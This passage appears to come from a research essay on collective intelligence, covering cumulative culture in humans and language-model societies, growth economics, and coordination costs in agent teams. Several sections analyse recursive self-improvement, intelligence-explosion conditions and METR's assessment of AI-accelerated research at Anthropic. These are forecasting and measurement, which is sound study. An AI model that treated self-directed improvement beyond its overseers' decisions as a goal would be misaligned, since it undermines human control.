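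Too much contact can also make a group less inventive. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students, in groups of six, to develop a virtual remedy for a virus from six ingredients. The most effective remedies required two separate intermediate discoveries, as Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* explains. In some groups, everyone could always see everyone else's results, while in others, people saw only their own subgroup's results.

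*The pitfalls of knowing more* (ASU News, 2016) reports that 58% of partly connected groups found the most complex remedies, while none of the fully connected groups did. If there were twelve groups of each kind, 58% would be seven groups, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 400 times. When everyone can see the first good discovery, they tend to copy it and stop looking for others. Partly separate subgroups are more likely to make two different discoveries, which they can combine when they later come into contact.

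*Greater than the sum of its parts?* models the same process for whole populations. Two populations with ten techniques each, none of them shared, can each try 45 pairs. Once they meet, they can also try 100 new pairs. In such a model, a small increase in population can have a disproportionately large effect. In Henrich's model, the effect is logarithmic because learners only improve a single skill and don't combine different ones.

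The task favored that result because it rewarded groups that pursued two paths. If only one path had led to the best remedy, groups in full contact would probably have found it faster. Without shared files, the AI agents in *AutoScientists* had the opposite problem of too little contact.

### Better brains or accumulated culture

Researchers have long disagreed about why humans became so much more capable than other apes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question in 2008 because they thought the answer bore on how suddenly AI might overtake people.

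Yudkowsky emphasises brains. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolution produced them by adjusting the same basic design for a few million years. Yet humans, unlike chimpanzees, can now fly to the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that modest improvements to a reasoner can have enormous effects, and that better brains made culture possible, among other things. If he is right, an AI that improves its own design might advance very rapidly.

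In Hanson's account, which emphasises culture, useful methods could build up once brains were good enough for people to copy one another reliably. Most later progress consisted of many small innovations spread over many people. If so, a single AI project would be unlikely to outpace the rest of the world, because it would have to replace everyone else's contributions.

Joseph Henrich takes a position similar to Hanson's on human history in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2016) summarise his claim that people can live in so many habitats because of the products of cumulative culture, not the "smartness" of individuals.

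The case of Burke and Wills partly supports Henrich's view. They had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but could not live where the Yandruwandha had lived for generations. The Polar Inuit and the islanders of Oceania also show how much capability can differ among people with similar brains. But comparisons among human groups can't show how much brains matter, because brains hardly differ between the groups. Showing that would require a comparison in which brains differ and culture is the same.

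The closest examples of human culture without a human brain are chimpanzees raised in human homes. They learned to use some human tools and signs, but none became able to live as a human adult does. So human culture without a human brain doesn't achieve much either. Brains and culture are therefore strong complements, and the total gain has no natural division between them, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. This evidence can't establish either brains or culture alone as the general explanation of why humans differ from apes.

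It may be easier to answer a narrower question, whether human brains were mainly better at reasoning or at learning from others. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at most problems about space, quantity and cause, but they were much better at learning a solution by watching someone. This supports Hanson and Henrich. However, a human brain still has years to develop at that age, and adults reason far better than toddlers or chimpanzees. Some of the adults' advantage comes from schooling and language, so it is again hard to separate the effects of brains from those of culture.

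Human brains had reached about their present size at least 200,000 years ago, while farming began about 12,000 years ago and industry about 250 years ago, so larger brains can't explain either change. They might still explain why cumulative culture took off in only one species of ape.

Mesoudi and Thornton conclude in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (2018) that some other species may meet the basic criteria for cumulative cultural evolution, but that only humans are known to meet more demanding ones. Henrich notes that orangutan and chimpanzee groups whose members have more chances to associate beyond close family also have larger sets of learned behaviours. Contact therefore seems to matter within these species too, although it has not led to anything like human technology.

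Even a clear answer about apes might not apply to AI. Early humans had to build up their culture from almost nothing, while an AI model trains on much of what people have already written down. Better reasoning could therefore give a model a large advantage without it having to repeat that history. But more capable models can also build up a culture of their own, and researchers have begun to test whether they do.

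### Cumulative culture among language models

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) built a small society of four different language models, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A generator produces problems near the limit of the models' ability, and each model writes its own solutions. The other three check each solution, which is kept only if all of them accept it. The models then rank the accepted solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory. Once there are 1,024 accepted solutions, every model trains on them.

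The table shows average scores on four tests of mathematics and science. The middle column gives the best result among six methods in which a model learns without the group.

| Score in % | Before | Best method without the group | In the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4 (1 billion parameters) | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
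| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

All four models improved most in the group, including Gemma, which had no stronger member to learn from. But they could get about two thirds of the total gain without the group. The group also needed three checks for every solution, so it probably used more computation per training example.

Zhuang also removed parts of the system one at a time. The full system averaged 54.8%, compared with 49.6% without the shared memory, 45.5% without the training on accepted solutions, and 37.8% without the peer checks. The four models had averaged 41.5% before training, so the society that passed on unchecked solutions ended up worse than it started. This decline resembles that of the populations in Henrich's model, but it has a different cause. A computer can copy a solution perfectly, so α is zero for the text itself, but it also copies any mistakes the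 solution contains.

Requiring every checker to accept a solution can filter out most errors even when each checker is unreliable. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and each of three checkers accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, all three accept 73% of the correct solutions and 0.8% of the wrong ones, so about 99% of the solutions that enter the memory are correct. Shared errors would weaken this filter, which may be one reason why groups of more similar models improved more slowly than Zhuang's mixed group.

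The experiment shows that small models can build on one another's checked work, but it doesn't show cumulative culture in the strict sense, which requires solutions that no member could have found alone with the same effort. Agents on EinsteinArena may have come closer by improving one another's arrangements of spheres.

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world where language-model agents live under ecological pressure, have limited cognitive abilities and can leave artefacts for others. When these conditions reinforced one another, agents extended earlier artefacts into long lineages, wrote down norms and set up forms of government. Under other conditions, their societies collapsed or stopped accumulating anything. *TerraLingua* concludes that intelligence, creativity and scale are not enough by themselves. But a long lineage of artefacts isn't necessarily useful, and tests like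 Zhuang's better measure whether a society of agents has become more capable.

With language models, researchers can also run the comparison that is missing for apes and humans. They can give weak and strong models the same stock of knowledge, or none, and measure all four combinations. In Zhuang's society, the two weakest models gained 15.8 and 18.9 points from shared knowledge, and the two strongest gained 9.8 and 8.8. Shared knowledge and ability therefore look like substitutes here, in log-odds as well as in points, whereas for apes and humans they look like complements. Both could be true if a reasoner needs some minimum ability to use what others have learned, but gains less once it could work most of it out alone. These four models cover only a narrow range of ability, and a better test would include models too weak to follow the solutions and models far stronger than any in the group.

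## Whether the gains compound over time

The four models in Zhuang's society trained on one another's checked solutions and improved more than when each learned alone. If a better group also finds new knowledge faster, even a small advantage can grow over many rounds. Economists have studied this kind of growth for decades because it may explain why people today are so much richer than their ancestors.

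### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) gives the strongest theoretical argument that the whole can exceed the sum of its parts. Most goods are *rival*, meaning one person's use gets in the way of another's. Two people can't use the same drill at once, for example. Ideas are *nonrival*, so any number of factories can use the same drill design at once.

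Suppose a factory makes 100 drills a day. An exact copy of it, with the same number of workers and machines, should make another 100. The copy needs its own workers and machines, but it can use the existing design. Doubling people and equipment is therefore enough to double output, and doubling the useful ideas as well must more than double it. In a simple version, output is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × N^(2/3),

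where A is the stock of ideas, K is equipment and N is the number of workers. Doubling K and N doubles output, and doubling A as well quadruples it.

The same formula shows when joining two groups is superadditive. If two isolated countries with equal numbers of people and machines have entirely different ideas, each country's stock of ideas doubles when they meet, and together they produce twice their previous total. If they have the same ideas, they produce no more than before. Real countries fall somewhere in between. Even different ideas can be partly redundant, since two designs for a drill may be worth little more than the better one. Copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge, so they can gain in this way only from what each copy learns later.

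### The research equation

Romer's argument about factories takes the ideas as given. Whether the gain compounds depends on how fast people find new ideas, which economists often describe with the equation

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ.

Here dA/dt is the rate of discovery, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries per year. If λ is 0.75, it multiplies discoveries by only 2^0.75 ≈ 1.68, because some researchers find the same things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the stepping-on-toes parameter. The agents in *AutoScientists* duplicated much of their work when they had no shared files.

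The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery. Some discoveries, such as calculus, make many later results easier to find, which raises φ. But people also tend to find the easy results first, which lowers it. The table shows what happens if the number of researchers stays constant.

| φ | Discoveries per year | Growth of knowledge in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Fall | Slows down |
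| 0 | Stay the same | Slows down |
| Between 0 and 1 | Rise | Slows down |
| 1 | Rise | Stays the same |
| Above 1 | Rise | Speeds up |

Romer assumed that φ was exactly 1. The economist Charles Jones objected in 1995 that growth should then have risen sharply as rich countries hired several times as many researchers, and it hadn't. If φ is below 1, steady growth requires an ever larger research workforce, and knowledge grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as that workforce. With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5, for example, 2% more researchers each year would produce 3% annual growth in knowledge.

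Automation could change this result even if discoveries remain just as hard to make. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computer chips, and A is the efficiency of its algorithms. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in step with A. The equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(λ + φ),

and growth speeds up if λ + φ is above 1. In the example, the sum is 1.25. Human researchers whose numbers didn't grow would make slower and slower progress in percentage terms, while AI researchers would make faster and faster progress.

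### Population and technology over a million years

Kremer tested a similar feedback loop on almost all of human history in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, more people have more ideas, so like Henrich, he expects larger populations to do better. But in his model, better technology also lets the land feed more people, so the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. Estimates going back to one million BC fit this pattern fairly well until the second half of the twentieth century.

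Under this rule, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 2,000 years. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to past population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The actual population by then was roughly 8.3 billion. Growth had slowed since the 1960s, mainly because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, which ended a loop that had run for thousands of years.

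Population figures for the distant past are largely educated guesses, so Kremer also compared landmasses that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age, and which presumably started with similar technology. By about 1500, the Old World, the largest of them, had the most advanced technology and nearly five people per square kilometre. The Americas had about 0.4 people per square kilometre and Australia about 0.03. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population had died out.

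Kremer's model predicts this order, but five landmasses are a very small sample. The Old World also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, and much of Australia is desert. Tasmania doesn't fit well. Henrich's estimate of 4,000 people implies a density of about 0.06 people per square kilometre, twice Kremer's figure for Australia, yet Tasmania's tools were simpler. Kremer's evidence makes it plausible that size and contact matter over thousands of years, but it isn't enough to estimate λ and φ reliably.

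### What larger cities produce

Cities offer a much larger sample. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the formula

Y = Y₀ × N^β

to data from many cities, where N is the population and Y is anything the city has or produces. If β is above 1, a city of two million produces more than two separate cities of one million.

| | β | Change per head when population doubles |
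|---|---|---|
| New patents (United States) | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes (United States) | 1.16 | +12% |
| Economic output (China) | 1.15 | +11% |
| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations (United States) | 0.77 | −15% |

With an exponent of 1.15, doubling the population multiplies output by 2^1.15 ≈ 2.22, which is about 11% more per head. A city ten times as large would produce about 41% more per head. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the extra output to social contact, which would also help explain why crime rises faster than population.

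Some of the gain may arise because ambitious and highly educated people often move to large cities. That would make a city look more productive without making anyone produce more. The exponents also depend on where researchers draw a city's boundary. In 2015, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues tried many definitions of city boundaries in England and Wales and found that income often rose roughly in proportion to population.

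Even if the exponent of 1.15 were reliable, it would describe a one-off gain from size. The gain compounds only if cities use the extra output to grow. Bettencourt and colleagues calculated that a city doing this would, like Kremer's population, become infinitely large in a finite time unless it ran short of resources. To avoid a collapse, it would need major innovations at shorter and shorter intervals.

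### More researchers for the same progress

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how much harder research has become in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s (Moore's law), but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Across the American economy, the research workforce, adjusted for wages, had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by almost half.

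These figures are good evidence that φ is below 1, but they don't rule out accelerating growth under automation. Transistor numbers grew at about 35% a year, while research effort grew 18-fold over four decades, or about 7% a year. The ratio of these growth rates, λ/(1 − φ), is therefore around 5. A ratio above 1 is equivalent to λ + φ being above 1, so chip research would easily have met the condition for accelerating growth if better chips could have done all the research. For the whole economy, the ratio is below one half.

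In *The Burden of Knowledge* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones proposed that research gets harder because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He found that, each decade, the age at which American inventors received their first patent had risen by about 0.6 years and their teams had grown by about 17%. Inventors had also become more specialised. People therefore need better institutions as knowledge grows, because no one can hold all the expertise that a project requires. The burden of learning should be lighter for AI, since a developer can train a model once and copy it.

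Genewein and colleagues argue that a developer could match the 18-fold increase in researchers for Moore's law in little more than a year, at the same cost, if AI could replace human researchers and effective computing power kept growing tenfold a year. But they add that this applies only to the thinking, because AI researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

### How a scarce partner caps the gain

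Economists describe such limits with a production function that has a constant *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With reasoning R and experiments E weighted equally, research effort is

F = [½ R^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

If σ is one half, this simplifies to

F = 2RE / (R + E).

With one unit of each, research effort is 1. The next table shows what happens when reasoning grows and experiments stay fixed. (The formula needs a different form when σ is exactly 1, and F is then the square root of R × E.)

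| Units of reasoning | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

When the elasticity σ is 0.5, unlimited reasoning at most doubles output. In general, the cap is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting output, so it rises to 16 times at σ = 0.8 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. Doubling the amount of reasoning multiplies output by between 1.33 and 1.46 in all three columns, so a laboratory could get impressive gains at first without learning whether it was about to reach a limit.

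Reasoning and experiments are complements in all three columns, but economists call them *gross complements* only when σ is below 1. In that case, abundant reasoning makes each additional experiment very valuable, but adding more reasoning alone soon achieves little. At σ = 0.5, a second unit of experiments adds 0.33 when there is one unit of reasoning and 1.94 when there are 100.

Human labor can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two ways AI can improve. More efficient AI does more research per unit of computing power, and more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the paper's model treats research tasks as complements, improving efficiency alone leaves the human tasks as a bottleneck.

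Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the idea to programming. If engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work, faster coding can at most double the amount of code they produce. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so either the other work took up much less than half their time or it was not a strict bottleneck. Progress may have grown less than the amount of code, because engineers may be testing more ideas that turn out not to work.

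### Whether computing power is the scarce partner in AI research

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and many improvements matter only in large models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) analyses whether algorithms could improve faster and faster without new hardware. In its model, research progress depends on both compute and labour, and σ measures how easily one can be substituted for the other. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when λ + φ is above 1, where λ measures the returns to additional research input and φ measures how past progress affects the rate of further progress. If σ is below 1, φ alone has to be above 1. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could already have produced an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

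One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If computing power is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have switched strongly towards it, and they did. The estimate was 2.58, which implies no cap on the gains.

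In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra reasoning is useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate settles the question. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power at most companies, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing power. That assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments constant.

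There are also theoretical arguments on both sides. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in 2026, lists several ways around a shortage of computing power. Researchers could learn more from small experiments, make experiments more efficient, choose methods that need less computing power, or find improvements that need no experiments. But more efficient experiments may not help if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models. As Whitfill and Wu point out, an algorithm that makes experiments more efficient makes the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion. If a company uses the savings to train larger models, it can run no more experiments at the largest scale than before.

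Past progress is a poor guide because computing power and algorithms improved together. The transformer, the design behind most language models, improves large models far more than small ones, so crediting researchers with the whole gain would overstate what they could have achieved on old hardware.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest a direct test in which an AI company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power. This would be expensive with human labour but cheaper with AI labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

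### Three ways for AI to improve AI

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms of recursive improvement and compare each to a process in human evolution:

- *Design*, which they compare to genes. AI finds better algorithms, training methods or chips. One example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that reduced the time needed to train a language model by 1%.
- *Data artifacts*, which they compare to culture. AI produces proofs, software, notes and worked solutions that it or other systems can reuse, either by looking them up or by training on them. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by training on its own games, with the same design throughout.
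- *Cooperation*, which works through division of labour. Specialists get more done with the same resources, so the group can afford more members, who can specialise further.

These mechanisms improve the reasoner, the shared knowledge and the institution. Genewein and colleagues suggest that design could play a much larger role for AI than it has in human history, because AI systems can change their own code, while people can't quickly rewrite their genes.

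The gains from cooperation compound only if the group reinvests them. Suppose specialisation makes a group 10% more productive, and it uses the gain to add 10% more members. If the larger group can specialise enough to gain another 5%, and each further gain is half the previous one, the total gain levels off at a little over 20%. If each gain is at least as large as the one before, the group keeps improving without anyone redesigning the AI model.

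Today's groups of agents may not have reached that point because, as Genewein and colleagues note, their gains often come from parallel work rather than specialisation. Parallel work saves time, as it did for Avalon-M1's teams, but it doesn't get more done with the same number of tokens, so it frees no computing power to reinvest. It can still speed up the other two mechanisms by delivering a design or a proof sooner.

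All three mechanisms depend on good evaluation. Genewein and colleagues warn that improvement could stall or go backwards if tests don't keep pace with the systems they measure. Zhuang's society got worse when it passed on unchecked solutions. A faster algorithm or a formal proof is easier to check than a better research strategy, so recursive improvement will probably be uneven.

### How strong the feedback loop has to be

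Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress in AI that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff or training computing power. To find out whether it is happening, they multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is how much algorithms improve, in percent, when research effort grows by 1%.
2. How much research effort rises when AI models become more capable.
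3. How much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first quantity at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, using an index of model capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. For the product to be above 1, the second must then be more than about 0.15, meaning that a one-point rise in the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%. From engineers' reports, they estimate that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is too low but rising.

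This calculation is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from a factor of 1.5 a year, for small models, to a factor of 10. With a factor of 10 and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

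Even a loop that passes the test may accelerate only for a while. Suppose a training run has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. The other stage still needs half the original computing power, so the run's efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a *growth spurt*. AI may also become much better at tasks that a program can check, including improving algorithms, without improving as quickly at other work in the economy.

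### Research at Anthropic in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look so far at such a loop inside a leading AI company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining computing power, staffing, surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees.

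METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures, apparently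 because reasoning models arrived.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted that analysis and most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each previously contributed half of the progress and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double total progress. If algorithms had contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

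Finding better algorithms requires both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and σ is 1, research effort is proportional to the square root of labour. Cotra is uncertain how much AI contributes, so she assumes algorithmic progress is 2 to 3 times faster and squares this to get a labour multiplier of 4 to 9. She raises the estimate to roughly 10 because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but self-reports may be unreliable, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI made them faster when they were slower with it.

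Cotra's calculation would have no solution with an elasticity of one half. Extra labour could at most double research effort, so it could not make algorithms improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast unless experiments also grew faster than before. METR's central estimate is some evidence against such a tight limit, provided Anthropic did not also speed up the growth of its research computing power.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in computing power probably contributed to the acceleration, because researchers who produce more ideas can make use of more experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both triple, progress triples, but tripling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.8. By this calculation, AI assistance explains less than half of the acceleration.

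METR and Tadepalli may partly disagree about how to divide credit for a gain that has no natural division. If AI made more experiments worthwhile, one can credit their results to AI or to the computing power. The disagreement still matters in practice, because if Tadepalli is right, limiting research computing power would slow progress considerably, even if the AI researchers kept getting better.

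METR measured the output of a system made up of a company's people, models, tools, experiments and working methods. The result is strong evidence that such a system can improve quickly, but METR had no similar company without AI assistance to compare it with, and couldn't separate the gains from organising agents well from the gains from better models. The doubled pace also doesn't establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because the company's outside inputs were growing too. AI could have raised the pace only once, or the pace could still be rising.

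## How coordination costs grow as members are added

A company that runs ten times as many AI researchers won't get ten times as much research if they spend much of their time waiting for one another, reading messages and repeating work. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner summed up this problem in a rule:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses.

A group's potential is what it would achieve if it made the best use of its members. *Process losses* are how far it falls short of that potential because members coordinate badly or try less hard than they would alone.

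In the 1880s, the French engineer Max Ringelmann had people pull on a rope alone and in groups, and found that a group pulled with less force than the sum of its members' individual pulls. Zarov and colleagues calculate that the total force grew as N^0.65 for N people. By that formula, eight people pull about 3.9 times as hard as one, which is about half the sum of their individual pulls.

Steiner's rule defines a group's loss as its potential output minus its actual output, so the size of the loss depends on how one estimates the potential. If the potential is what members would produce separately, a group that divides its work well can exceed it, and the loss becomes a gain. The rule doesn't predict how losses grow with group size, which requires an account of how members slow one another down.

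### Brooks's count of links

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why coordination gets harder as a team grows. If every member of a group of n has to talk to every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 links. That is 1 link for two people, 10 for five, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. Newcomers also take up the time of the people who train them, and someone has to divide the work again. Adding people to a late software project therefore tends to make it later, which programmers call Brooks's law.

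Brooks's count of possible pairs is an upper limit, because most members of a large group never need to talk to each other. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group could have formed about 50 million pairs. They sent only one message for every 18 or 19 pairs while working on the problem. Some of those messages may have had many readers, but the group still got by with far fewer exchanges than the count allows.

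### Amdahl's limit and Gunther's peak

Even members who never talk can't always work at the same time. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much this limits the gain from adding processors. Suppose a job takes one member an hour, and only one member at a time can work on a share σ of it. N members split the rest evenly, so the job takes σ + (1 − σ)/N hours. The speed-up is

1 / (σ + (1 − σ)/N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1)).

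The sequential part takes σ hours however many members join, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/σ. If 5% of the job is sequential, the limit is 20.

Amdahl's formula treats contact between members as free. In 1993 Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, added its cost. Suppose each member has to keep up with every other, and each of these contacts takes κ hours of the member's time. Every member then spends κ(N − 1) hours on the others, and the job takes

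σ + (1 − σ)/N + κ(N − 1)

hours. One divided by this time gives Gunther's formula for the speed-up:

C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1)).

As members join, the part of the time that they share shrinks and the part that they spend on one another grows. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) gives the size at which the speed-up peaks:

N = √((1 − σ)/κ).

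Liang's formula for the best team of people working with AI has the same form. The table uses σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.001. This value of κ means that each contact takes a thousandth of the time one member would need to do the whole job.

| Members | Speed-up with free contact (Amdahl) | Speed-up with costly contact (Gunther) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
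| 950 | 19.6 | 1.0 |

The group is fastest at about 31 members, when it works about 9 times as fast as one member. A hundred members are slower than ten, and 950 are no faster than one. Halving the contact time κ moves the peak to 44 members but raises the best speed-up only from 9.0 to 10.7, because the sequential 5% of the work still takes as long as before.

*Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) calls the decline beyond the peak a negative return on investment and compares it to Brooks's law. It considers such declines normal in business software, citing test results for WebSphere, an IBM program for running web applications. Whether a group of agents should show the same decline depends on who talks to whom. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) explains that the κ term assumes that each unit interacts with all the others, or with a constant fraction of them.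 If members deal only with a few neighbours, the coordination cost per member need not grow as the group does.

Both formulas also assume a job of fixed size, as Liang's does. In 1988 John Gustafson observed that people with more processors often take on bigger jobs. If the sequential part stays the same while the rest grows in proportion to the number of members, 100 members do about 95 times as much work in the same time.

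### Testing the formulas on coding teams

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's formula directly. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming subtasks, such as functions for a mathematics library, and varied how many subtasks depended on others. They assigned subtasks to agents in advance to minimize coordination.

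| Independent subtasks | Sequential share σ | Amdahl's limit for five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The speed-ups ranked in the order the formula predicts, and teams gained almost nothing on the mostly sequential sets. On the most parallel sets, the typical speed-up was about 2.2, significantly below the limit. Teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash caused most of the shortfall, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close enough to the limit that the difference could be due to chance.

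In another experiment, the agents had to divide up the subtasks themselves. The median speed-up across all teams fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote one another's files and started on functions before the parts those functions depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents also exchanged more messages and had more rounds in which they communicated without finishing anything.

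Amdahl's formula never gives a speed-up below 1, so it can't describe these teams. Gunther's formula can, but only if contact between members takes a lot of time. Under his formula, five agents are slower than one when σ + 5κ is more than 1. With half the job sequential, κ would have to exceed 0.1, a hundred times its value in the example above. Mieczkowski and colleagues left fitting Gunther's formula to future work, and five team sizes would be too few to test the shape of its curve well anyway.

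The comparison also makes assigning subtasks in advance look better than it would in practice. The researchers knew exactly how the subtasks depended on one another and did the planning themselves, and their planning time wasn't counted. An agent in charge of a real project would have to work out those dependencies first and would sometimes get them wrong. Still, difficulty in sharing code also appears outside this experiment. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

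On the mostly sequential sets, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average but were only 1.13 times as fast.

### Overhead and errors in four kinds of team

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared two ways of assigning work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared four structures with a single agent on six benchmarks:

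- *Independent*: agents work separately, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them.
- *Decentralised*: agents debate with one another in rounds.
- *Centralised*: a lead agent hands out work, checks it and combines the results.
- *Hybrid*: there is a lead agent, but the others can also contact one another.

Kim and colleagues counted the reasoning turns each structure needed. They also used the tokens in each run's records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The table lists this estimate as error spread, with a single agent set to 1.

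| | Turns per task | Extra turns | Error spread | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

A lead agent that checks work before combining it can stop a mistake from reaching the final answer, which would explain why errors spread least in centralised teams. In independent teams, every mistake goes straight through. (The separate agents that did well on BrowseComp had a selector, which these teams lacked.)

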